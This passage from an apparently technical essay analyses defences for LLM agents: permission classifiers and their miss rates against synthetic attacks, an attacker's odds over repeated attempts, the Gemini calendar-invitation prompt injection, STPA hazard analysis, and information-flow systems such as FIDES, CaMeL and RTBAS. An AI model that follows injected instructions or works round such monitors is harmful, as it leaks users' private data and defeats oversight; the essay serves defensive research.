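Another group in Yan's study wrote standing rules before the day began, and blocked only about 40% of the same actions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two times out of three. Letting users write their own rules did not help much when they used most of the rules to postpone the decision.

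Coding agents rarely explain their requests as clearly as Yan's assistant did. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the usual production prompt as a raw command on a single line. Such a command may not reveal what it does. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

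A product that learns from past approvals could make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the pressure to deliver, so it is poor evidence of what a user will want. Refusals can be unclear too. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the boundary.

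### What a classifier misses

Claude Code's auto mode already bases its decisions on more than one call. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's text. Leaving out the results keeps injected instructions away from the classifier, and leaving out the agent's text prevents a persuasive explanation from influencing the verdict. But these omissions often prevent the classifier from determining where a value came from. With those inputs, it could not distinguish the two Northwind traces, which differ only in the result of `list_events`.

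In that earlier account, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded what its user authorised. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

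Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the results to improve the classifier, and its miss rate on the full set of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. If an attacker makes ten attempts and each has an independent 7% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%.

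The 52% figure relies on a strong assumption, that the ten attempts are independent. If they are nearly identical, the classifier will tend to miss all of them or none, and the chance of at least one miss stays closer to 7%. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than 52%. Auto mode limits the number of attempts by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. But if each independent attempt has a 7% chance of being missed, the chance of at least one miss is about 20% after three attempts and 77% after 20, and the attacker can also target other users.

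These figures don't measure the danger in ordinary use. Anthropic points out that the attacks were synthetic and designed to find the classifier's failures, so the miss rate on real traffic may be quite different. An attacker also has to get the agent to attempt the harmful action before the classifier's mistake matters.

Another test gave a much more favourable result. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three models. This is good evidence that the whole system resists known kinds of attack, but weaker evidence about the classifier. With the permission checks off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, so the models themselves provided most of the resistance. The attacks were also developed against an older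 model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who adapted them to the current system might succeed more often.

A small residual risk is acceptable for many uses, but Doshi and colleagues argue that in settings such as medical records, even an unlikely leak may be too much. They also note that a model checking outgoing emails might not infer from an appointment's title that the appointment is private. For example, nothing in the title "Northwind call" shows that the call is confidential.

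### Permission checks that keep a record

The argument from the Northwind traces applies to checks that have no record of earlier actions, but access control can use such a record. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, ranked policies by how much information about the past a monitor needs to enforce them. Memoryless policies, which depend only on the current action, need the least, and policies that depend on the full history need the most. Policies that need only the set of past actions, without their order, fall in between. That set is enough to enforce one of Fong's examples, in which a program that has opened a network connection counts as a browser from then on and may no longer read the user's files.

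*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes a well-known rule of this kind. A financial analyst may first open the files of any oil company. After opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst may not open those of its competitor, Oil Company B, but may still open a bank's. Whether the analyst may open Oil Company B's files therefore depends on what the analyst has already opened, so the computer has to keep a record of who has accessed what.

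Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* applies the idea to agents with a system that keeps a history of the session and refuses prohibited combinations of action types, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external message. Muruaga tested it by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the result would not depend on whether a model resisted manipulation. On AgentDojo, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100%, depending on the domain, to zero in all four. The agent's task completion rate also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 in another.

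Muruaga's proof covers only combinations on the prohibited list, and it holds only if the system decides on actions one at a time. A rule about action types, like Schneider's ban on sending after reading, would also block the harmless Northwind email along with the leak. To tell the two apart, a monitor needs information about the data, such as who may read each event.

The record also has to be up to date when the action takes effect. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily budget of 10. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit. If the system checks both requests before carrying out either, it allows both, and the team spends 11. Peng and Wu call this stale authorisation. It can affect human approval too, because another agent may use up the budget while a person is deciding. Zhou and Zhang recommend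 that a system check the remaining budget and reserve part of it in one indivisible step, so that two agents cannot both claim the last of it.

### The version of the argument that survives

The argument therefore applies only to permission checks that decide on each call without using the earlier events that determine whether the call is harmful. Such a check cannot give a useful guarantee against the leak in the Northwind example, however good its rule or model. A single-call check can be enough when the harm lies in one call. For example, a rule that an agent may never call a deletion tool is easy to enforce without any history, provided that the agent has no other way to delete things.

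The argument also does not show that written rules prevent more harm in practice than a good classifier. A rule that omits one way of sending data out, such as the calendar event in the Gemini attack, will miss that route every time, while a classifier might catch most attempts. A classifier can also respond to dangers that nobody thought to write a rule for. But in the cases a rule covers, rewording or repeating a request does not change the verdict. Developers can use both. Auto mode, for example, applies users' permission rules before the classifier, except for rules so broad that they would let arbitrary code bypass the classifier.

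A guarantee against harmful combinations of tool calls thus needs a monitor that keeps the relevant part of the trace, including where data came from, and applies a fixed rule to it. The rule must cover each such combination, so someone must first work out which combinations are dangerous. Doshi and colleagues use hazard analysis for this.

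## Deriving safety requirements with System-Theoretic Process Analysis

To analyze hazards in agents, Doshi and colleagues adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson's premise is that accidents can come from inadequate control of how parts interact, even if every part works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the method's main guide, gives an example from the car ferries of Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferry's motion triggered the devices in the parked cars, so nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

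Engineers using older hazard analysis methods look mainly for failures. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis, they consider, for each component, what happens if it fails. Neither method suits the ferry case, because the devices, the cars and the ferry all did what their designers intended.

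Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, has to keep a process within limits by acting on it and receiving feedback about it. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce those limits, whether because a part broke or because nobody imposed the right limit. Leveson and Thomas turn this idea into four steps, which a developer could apply to the calendar agent as follows.

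### Step one: losses and hazards

A loss is harm to anything a stakeholder values. Examples include a death, a leak of sensitive information and a damaged reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if circumstances outside the system are bad enough. Designers can control hazards, but not the outside circumstances that turn them into losses. For example, the calendar agent's designer can control what the email contains, but not whether Bob reads it or repeats its contents.

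A hazard must also be a state that the designers never want. "The agent has access to private events" fails this test, because the agent needs that access to find conflicts. For the calendar agent, the first step might produce three hazards:

| Hazard | Loss it can lead to |
|---|---|
| H-1: Someone can read details of an event that they may not see | The user loses privacy |
| H-2: An attendee has the wrong time or place for an event | An attendee misses a meeting or wastes time |
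| H-3: The calendar differs from what the user agreed to | The user misses an important appointment |

Analysts negate a hazard to get a constraint on the whole system. For example, H-1 gives the constraint that the system must not let anyone read the details of an event they are not allowed to see. Analysts can add a second constraint for when the first one fails, such as requiring the system to warn the user if private details leak.

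### Step two: the control structure

Next, the analyst draws a diagram of which controllers act on what, and what feedback they receive. For the calendar agent, the diagram has three connections:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The agent | Editing the calendar, accepting or refusing a new time | The agent's question about the conflict |
| Agent | The calendar | `update_event` | Results of `list_events` |
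| Agent | What attendees know about an event | `send_email` | None from the attendees |

Every controller acts on a model of what it controls, and that model can be wrong even when the controller works perfectly. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut off the descent engines at touchdown. The sensors on the landing legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this noise, but the software requirements did not include it, so the software registered a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. The calendar agent's model of the calendar is the information in its context, which may be incomplete or out of date.

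The diagram shows two gaps. The user agrees to a new time but does not see the text of the email before it goes out, so the user cannot correct it. The agent also has no tool for reading mail, so if Bob replies that he cannot come at three, the agent does not receive his answer and the meeting stays at three.

### Step three: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types: the controller fails to give a needed action, gives a harmful one, gives an action at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or holds an action for the wrong duration. The analyst checks each action in the diagram for all four types.

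| Type | `send_email` | `update_event` |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent does not email an attendee after moving an event (H-2) | The agent does not move the meeting after the user has agreed to it (H-3) |
| Given when harmful | The agent emails someone details of an event that they may not see (H-1) | The agent changes an event without the user's agreement (H-3), or writes private details into an event that others can read (H-1) |
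| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent announces a new time before the calendar has accepted it (H-2) | The agent acts on an old copy of the calendar and overwrites a change the user has since made (H-3) |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable to a single call | Not applicable to a single call |

The fourth type concerns actions with a duration, such as braking, but it can matter for software too. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), training material by an MIT researcher and two Google employees, applies it to returning an online service to an earlier version. Google does this in stages, first for 1% of the service, then 10%, then all of it, so an engineer can stop too soon and leave part of the service running the faulty version. Similarly, if an analyst treats "notify all attendees" as one action, stopping after three of eight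 people belongs under the fourth type. If each person requires a separate call, failing to notify the other five belongs under the first type.

Each entry needs a context, because almost any action is safe in some situations and unsafe in others. The context may include earlier actions and where data came from, so the table can cover dangerous combinations of tool calls. Thirty tools allow 24.3 million sequences of five calls, but their table has only 120 cells. The analyst does not have to list the sequences, only to work out which circumstances make each call dangerous. This is still the hard part, and the table does not automate it.

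Each unsafe action then becomes a constraint on its controller. For example, the harmful email in the second row leads to the rule that the agent must not send anyone details of an event they are not allowed to see.

### Step four: loss scenarios

The final step is to explain how each unsafe action could come about, and how a hazard could arise even if the controller acts correctly. Thomas has since given this step a fixed form. In the version that Thomas and colleagues teach, the analyst looks for a cause at each of four places in the control loop. For the hazard that someone reads details they may not see, the calendar agent might yield these scenarios:

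- **The controller.** The calendar data shows that Bob is not a guest at the appointment, but the agent mentions it anyway because its instructions tell it to explain every change.
- **The feedback.** `list_events` returns titles and times without guest lists, so the agent has no information about who may see the appointment.
- **The path of the action.** The agent writes to Bob alone, but his address now forwards to a whole team, including people who are not invited to the meeting.
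- **The controlled process.** The agent moves the meeting correctly, and the calendar service then sends its own notice of the change to people who are not invited.

The scenarios need different remedies. Clearer instructions might help with the first, and a change to the tool would help with the second. Filtering the text of the agent's emails would not prevent the last, since the agent did not write the notice. Leveson and Thomas extend the step to security by having the analyst also consider how an adversary could cause each fault. For instance, attackers can tamper with feedback, as they did in the January 2026 attack on Gemini by placing instructions in a calendar invitation.

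### A shorter version for agents

Doshi and colleagues adapt this procedure. They begin with the stakeholders, both direct, such as the user, and indirect, such as the other attendees. They list what each stakeholder values and restate each value as a loss. For example, a user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. Attendees value timely communication, so a delay in hearing about changes is another. They then look for behaviour that could cause each loss, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements.

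Most of this corresponds to the first step in the handbook, which also moves from stakeholders to values to losses. As described, the adaptation has no control structure or table of unsafe control actions. Developers go straight from a loss to the behaviour that might cause it. This saves much work and requires little training, and a control structure diagram may seem unnecessary for an agent with three tools.

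The shorter version produces two requirements for the calendar agent. REQ1 limits notification emails to "only essential event details" (time, location, title and description) and forbids private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it. Under REQ2, the agent "shall promptly notify all other event attendees of the change" after updating an event.

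Both requirements are sensible, but they leave much of the table above uncovered. Neither addresses Bob's unread reply. An agent could also satisfy both while moving the user's most important meeting to 3 a.m., as long as it told everyone. It could even write the reason for a change into the description of a shared event, since REQ1 covers only emails.

Doshi and colleagues offer the two requirements as examples of what the analysis might produce, and elsewhere they mention rescheduled priority meetings and overwritten events as risks. A careful developer could find the missing cases without a table, but a table makes them easier to notice because a missing case for `update_event` appears as an empty cell.

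### What changes when a requirement becomes a rule

A program cannot check whether an email contains only what is essential, so Doshi and colleagues rewrite each requirement as a specification. SPEC1 makes all details of an event private from people who do not attend it. Anything derived from private information must be at least as private, and the user can confirm an item's label. An email may contain only data that its recipient is entitled to see. Under SPEC2, each `update_event` call "must be directly followed by one send_email to every event attendee".

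| In the requirement | In the specification |
|---|---|
| Only essential details | No equivalent |
| Private information | Details of events that the recipient does not attend, and anything derived from them |
| The user authorises a disclosure | The user confirms a label |
| Promptly | Directly after the update |
| Notify attendees of the change | One `send_email` call to each attendee, whatever it says |

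SPEC1 drops the word "essential", which makes it more permissive than REQ1. Suppose the agent moves the budget review because of the Northwind call, and Bob is a guest at both. REQ1 forbids telling Bob about the call, because the call is not the time, location, title or description of the budget review. SPEC1 allows it, because Bob may see both events. SPEC1 also covers only information from the calendar. If the user types "move it, I can't face Bob before lunch", REQ1 forbids the agent to pass on that remark because it is a personal reason for the update, but SPEC1 does not protect it because it is not an event detail.

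In other cases SPEC1 is stricter. The agent chose three o'clock because the medical appointment occupied noon, so the new time is partly derived from a private event. Taken literally, SPEC1 makes the new time private from Bob, who has to know it. The user's approval of the time might count as confirming that Bob may have it, but someone must decide that it does. Tracking derived information with a monitor is a problem for data-flow rules in general.

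The translation also makes the requirement easier to verify, because SPEC1 replaces a judgement about what is private with a guest list that a program can look up. Hong and colleagues do not count a requirement as verifiable if it leaves a word such as "private" or "necessary" undefined. The guest list is only an approximation, however, because a spouse may know all about an appointment without being invited to it, and a shared event may contain a note that the user would rather keep from some guests.

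SPEC2 specifies the order of actions instead of their timing. An agent that updates an event, does nothing for three hours and then sends the emails satisfies the rule without notifying anyone promptly. A blank email would also satisfy SPEC2. REQ2 covers only the "other" attendees, but SPEC2 covers every attendee, so the agent would have to email its own user as well. Better drafting could fix these problems, but rules on order also raise the separate question of whether a monitor can make an agent send the emails at all.

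A tool that sends only a fixed message would recover some of what the translation loses. But then the agent could no longer negotiate a new time in free text, which is one reason Doshi and colleagues give for using an agent instead of a conventional program.

### Evidence that the method finds hazards

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older techniques, including fault trees and failure modes analysis, STPA found all the causes they found and many more, at lower cost. They also report that in some cases only STPA identified the cause of an accident that had already happened without the analysts' knowledge. But Leveson and Thomas both have a stake in the method, and they refer readers to workshop presentations for details, so their claims need independent support.

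The narrower claim, that the methods are designed to find different things, is easier to accept. Slides hosted by the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) distinguish unreliable but safe systems from reliable but unsafe ones. Failure modes analysis can find unreliable parts, including those that pose no danger. The calendar agent's leak belongs in the reliable but unsafe group, because the email tool delivered exactly what the agent gave it.

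Thomas and colleagues report that engineers at Google used STPA to find seven critical flaws in 26 hours, in a design that was already approved and ready to ship. They also report that STPA had several times identified serious flaws weeks before those flaws caused a major outage. The outages confirm that those warnings were correct. But without the number of warnings that were not followed by an outage, or the results of an ordinary design review, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from STPA and how much from 26 hours of careful attention.

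Researchers have also begun to apply STPA to AI. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used it to organise the ways in which people might lose control of an AI system. They compiled prompts that help an analyst look for AI-specific causes in each part of a control loop. They assume a simple loop and do not yet cover multi-agent systems.

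Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a coding agent used inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They did not use fault trees because a gradual loss of control may have no single triggering event, or failure modes analysis because it examines components one at a time. Their control structure has a safety team, a software engineer and the agent, all acting directly or indirectly on the company's code. In one unsafe control action, the safety team shuts the agent down too late, after it has produced something harmful. This could happen because the company's approval procedure is slow or because the warning is waiting in a queue.

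STPA can produce requirements for people and procedures that no specification of the agent's behaviour will cover. For example, a rule on the agent's tool calls would not make the safety team respond faster. But Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, and they did not confirm that the hazards they identified occur in practice or test whether the resulting requirements would prevent harm.

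### Letting language models do the analysis

STPA involves a lot of repetitive work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small system with 20 control actions. If each action has one entry for each of the four types of unsafe control action, there are 80 unsafe control actions, and four loss scenarios for each of them makes 320. The work grows only in proportion to the number of control actions, but this is already a lot for a small team to write and keep up to date.

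They gave GPT-4o the handbook's diagram of an aircraft braking system and had it generate 50 unsafe control actions. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of them correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. For loss scenarios, the figure was 49 out of 50. Earlier studies had found that at most about half of such output was correct.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks. The prompt also listed hazards from unrelated systems, such as a satellite that cannot collect data, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned these hazards. The graders accepted all 22 as correct and useful, although the diagram showed aircraft brakes. The example is also public, so it may have been in the model's training data, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge. They measured how much of the output was right but didn't measure how many dangers the model missed.

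Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, tried to reduce omissions by having a program create the table that a language model fills in. The model first names the controllers and their actions. The program then creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or explain why none applies. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

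They then had the tool analyse its own design, and checked the text for 29 safety principles. A pair of strong models recovered 26 of them, and a weaker pair recovered only 15. Both pairs had to fill every slot, so that rule alone does not ensure a good analysis. The counts are approximate because the check relied on matching words. Tetteh and colleagues also list typical faults of such tools, including citing safety standards that do not exist and writing constraints too vague to test.

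The largest of these runs came from Hong and colleagues in April 2026. They needed a realistic set of security and safety requirements for an agent that handles electronic medical records, and first had GPT-5.2 write 50 from a description of the agent and its tools. To broaden the set, they ran an automated STPA tool with GPT-5. It produced 5,138 candidates, which they reduced in stages:

| Stage | Requirements remaining |
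|---|---|
| Output of the automated analysis | 5,138 |
| Random sample of 4% | 205 |
| Sorting into ten groups, with a model merging the contents of each | 77 |
| Second random sample | 20 |
| Splitting compound requirements into single ones | 43 |
| Removing duplicates | 38 |

Together with the first 50, this made 88 requirements. Hong and colleagues reviewed them by hand and set 31 aside because they only gave information, concerned the wider system rather than the agent's behaviour, or were invented and could not be carried out with the agent's tools.

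Random sampling was reasonable for a study that needed a manageable and unbiased set, but it would be a poor way to protect patients. A requirement that appeared only once among the 5,138 had about a 1% chance of being selected in both rounds of sampling, if merging left it intact. One that appeared in 50 slightly different versions had about an 87% chance of entering the first sample at least once. The procedure therefore favours dangers that recur in the model's output, whereas the main reason to do a hazard analysis is to find those that people tend to overlook.

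A hospital would need to rank the candidates instead. STPA helps somewhat because each requirement traces back through an unsafe action and a hazard to a loss, so analysts can address the worst losses first. But an expert would still have to read thousands of candidates or trust a model to discard the right ones.

### Completeness and judgement

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe control action as "provably complete". This is plausible, since a controller either gives an action or does not, and an action it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. However, the proof does not cover the contexts in which an action is unsafe. An analyst may fill in the cell for harmful uses of `update_event` without realising that other people can read an event's description. An analyst who leaves a tool out of the control structure will have no cell for it.

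Thomas's fixed form for scenarios partly addresses this problem. According to Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, its purposes include helping beginners who get stuck and giving reviewers a way to find gaps. Repeating the analysis as the design changes also helps, and Leveson and Thomas expect later steps to uncover hazards that the first step missed. None of this proves that the list of dangers is complete. Even if a monitor guarantees that an agent never breaks SPEC1, harm can still come through a channel that SPEC1 does not mention.

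The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts, working from the same documents, would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards, but they argue that all qualitative safety methods involve such judgement and that STPA makes it open to audit. A reviewer can trace each rule for the calendar agent back to the loss it should prevent and dispute any link in between. Omissions are harder to spot this way, so a second team working independently would probably find more of them than a reviewer who only reads the first team's results.

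Leveson and Thomas leave the choice of losses to the stakeholders, and note that management, regulators or customers may define them. These groups can disagree. For example, the calendar agent's user wants to keep a medical appointment private, while an employer who pays for the agent may regard an unexplained change to a client meeting as a loss. Bob is a stakeholder too, but he has no say unless someone consults him. Carlucci and colleagues define losses from the AI developer's point of view and assign harm to society to a separate, higher level of analysis. STPA requires the analyst to write down the chosen losses at the start, where the people left out can object, but it does not determine whose losses should count.

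## Rules on where data may flow

Under SPEC1, an email must not contain anything derived from an event that its recipient is not allowed to see. To check this, a monitor needs a record of where the email's contents came from. Information-flow control keeps this record as labels attached to the data. It carries the labels along whenever a program computes something new from that data, and blocks any transfer that the labels forbid. Dorothy Denning gave the method its standard mathematical form in 1976.

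### Labels and how they combine

Denning's model orders labels by how restrictive they are. The notation a ⊑ b means that data with label a may flow to a place with label b, because b is at least as restrictive. The join of two labels, a ⊔ b, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If a program computes z from x and y, then

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

and data x may flow to a destination d only if

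label(x) ⊑ label(d).

For confidentiality, a label can be the set of people who may read the data. A label with fewer readers is more restrictive, so the join of two labels is the intersection of their sets. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document, and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both. An agent may send an email only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

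Labels can also record integrity, meaning how far to trust the data's origin. The simplest version has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and anything computed from both kinds of data is untrusted. A monitor can then refuse a payment if untrusted data might have influenced it.

Joining labels never makes them less restrictive. An agent therefore cannot remove a label by copying, translating or summarising the data, however many steps it takes.

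### Why one private event blocks every email

In the calendar example, only the user may read the medical appointment, so its label is {user}. Bob is a guest at the work meeting, so that event's label is {user, Bob}. The agent's context starts with the user's request, which contains nothing private.

| Step | Label of the new text | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Everyone | Everyone |
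| `list_events` returns the appointment | {user} | {user} |
| `list_events` returns the work meeting | {user, Bob} | {user} |
| The agent writes an email to Bob | {user} | {user} |

Bob is not in the set {user}, so the monitor blocks the email. It would block even an email that contained only the sentence "Our meeting is now at three", because the label depends on what was in the context when the agent wrote the email, not on the email's contents. After one call to `list_events`, the agent can write only to people who may see every event in the calendar. Researchers use the term over-tainting for cases like this, where data gets a stricter label than its contents require.

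In an ordinary program, the code shows which variables each result depends on. A language model computes its output from the whole context, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which parts affected the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this as an open problem and concludes that, for now, the output has to carry all the labels of the input. Trust labels spread the same way, so once an agent has read one email from a stranger, its whole context is untrusted and it can make no payments for the rest of the task.

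Doshi and colleagues suggest that the calendar agent could mask unrelated events from its context before it writes the email. That would prevent the leak and still let Bob hear about the change, but something has to decide which events are unrelated. Existing systems differ mainly in how they make or avoid that decision.

### Hiding values from the planner

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft agent that keeps restricted data out of the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with the context's label. If adding a field would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the field's value in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can use that name as an argument in a later call. After the planner chooses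 the call, FIDES fills in the value, then checks each argument's own label.

This is enough when the right calls don't depend on what the data contains, as in "forward my last three emails". If the user wants a summary of the emails, the planner passes the variable to a quarantined model, a second model with no tools, and the summary goes into another variable. Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023.

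The calendar agent is harder, because it has to find out whether there is a conflict before it can choose a call. FIDES allows for this by letting the planner ask the quarantined model questions with restricted answers. The calendar task might go like this:

1. `list_events` returns both events, and FIDES puts their titles, times and guests into variables.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the new event overlaps another, and allows only "yes" or "no" as the answer.
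3. The planner reads the answer, "yes", and asks which of eight working hours is free.
4. The user agrees to three o'clock, and the planner calls `update_event`.
5. The planner emails the meeting's guests, using variables for the meeting's title and new time.

FIDES would allow the variable with the meeting's title to go to Bob but would block the one with the appointment's title. The planner couldn't describe the appointment in its own words either, because it has never read the title.

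It has still learned that there is a conflict and which hour is free, and both facts are private. Each FIDES label therefore records how much information a value can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among eight hours at most three. A policy can allow such small amounts while blocking free text. The limit applies to each answer separately, so many small answers can add up, and twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one possibility among a million.

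Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark, which has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the team chat service Slack. They treated a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent using GPT-4o. With the checks, no attack succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES. When they switched off the checks but kept the variables, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because the planner could then open an untrusted variable and continue.

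The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The label checks cut the basic agent's average completion rate over the four settings from 84% to 42%, which gives a rough idea of how much over-tainting limits the agent. FIDES recovers only eight of the lost percentage points. The checks don't lower the basic agent's completion rate in Travel, because many of the tools there are allowed to act on untrusted data.

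Part of the remaining loss came from the model. GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a stronger model at the time. Current models would probably do better. But in about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right tool calls depend on the content of the data. Some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

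These experiments provide little evidence about the calendar agent. Costa and colleagues used variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data, and left out the restricted answers because few of the benchmark's tasks needed them.

### Writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from data more strictly. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program for the whole task without reading any untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program, attaches a label to every value, and checks the labels before each tool call. Where a step requires understanding text, the program calls a quarantined model. For the calendar agent, a simplified program might be:

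```
events = list_events()
clash = find_overlap(events, new_event)
if clash:
    new_time = ask_user(free_slots(events))
    update_event(clash.id, new_time)
    for person in clash.guests:
        send_email(person, "Our meeting is now at " + new_time)
```

The appointment's title cannot get into the email because no line of the program puts it there. An attacker who hides instructions in an event's title cannot add such a line, because the model writes the program before the interpreter reads the calendar. The drawback is that the model has to write a program that covers everything the task might require. This is hard if the agent has to negotiate a new time by email, because the program must handle whatever Bob might reply.

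Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times per task with each of two models, in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, a later version of their paper on the LLMbda calculus. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with one model and 34 with the other when its label policies were off, and 18 of 48 with each when they were on. Because there were only 16 tasks, the uncertainty range for the 18 of 48 is wide, from about 11% to 64%. Another group tested CaMeL with its policies on and got a similar result on Slack tasks, 7 of 21.

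Most of the protection came from planning first. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs with the policies off and in none of 588 with the policies on. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack requires a tool call that the user's task gives the model no reason to write, such as sending money when the task is to summarise recent transactions. This leaves only 47 combinations that test the labels.

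Planning first can also fail when a task tells the agent to follow the instructions in a file. Given one such task, CaMeL's model wrote a program that went through the file and called whichever tool each instruction named. With the policies off, whoever wrote the file could then decide what the agent did.

### Tracking only the data that mattered

A different approach lets the model read the data but tries to work out which parts each output needs. Permissive information-flow analysis, by Siddiqui and colleagues, looks for a smaller set of inputs that would give a comparable response. It then generates the response again from that set alone and attaches only that set's labels. The search can be slow. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the optimised version needs 16 to 64 extra model calls when there are four to six levels of labels.

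In RTBAS, Zhong and colleagues replace the search with a single prediction. Before each step, a screener marks the parts of the context it predicts will be needed for the next output. RTBAS joins the labels of those parts and, before the model writes the output, removes everything with a label more restrictive than the joined one. One screener is a language model that receives the context in numbered pieces. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output.

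For the email to Bob, a good screener would select the work meeting but not the appointment. The context would then have the label {user, Bob}, and RTBAS would remove the appointment, so the model could not mention it.

Zhong and colleagues argue that the screener's mistakes make RTBAS less useful but not less secure. If the screener overlooks something the email needs, RTBAS removes that text and the email is worse. If it wrongly selects the appointment, the email gets the label {user} and RTBAS asks the user before sending it. This is much better than trusting the screener and dropping labels, but the argument has two gaps. A user who approves the email without reading it can still leak the appointment, and people often approve such prompts. The screener also reads the private text to choose what to select, so its choice can reveal a little about that text.

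On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy. With the language-model screener, task completion fell by less than 1% under attack and by 10% without attacks. With the attention screener, it fell by 3% under attack and by 7.4% without attacks. On Slack tasks, however, completion without attacks was only 22% with the language-model screener and 33% with the attention screener, because many of those tasks involve acting on untrusted web pages.

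Zhong and colleagues also built 37 tests of accidental leaks, which resemble the calendar example more closely. The language-model screener caused needless questions in 3 of them, compared with 11 for a system that asks about every call. In 4 others, it hid private data when it should have asked the user for permission to use it. RTBAS increased the running time on banking tasks from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds.

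*GIF* (2026) measures how much information flows from each part of the input to the output, instead of making a yes-or-no judgement. It estimates how much a small change to each part would change the output, and treats a large effect as a large flow. Someone still has to decide how large an effect matters, and an attacker may need only a single bit of information.

### What an agent reveals by acting

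So far, the private data has reached Bob by being copied or paraphrased, which is an explicit flow. Data can also leak through the choice of action, which is an implicit flow. The program above sends its email only if there is a clash, so even if the email mentions only the new time, Bob learns that something else came up at noon.

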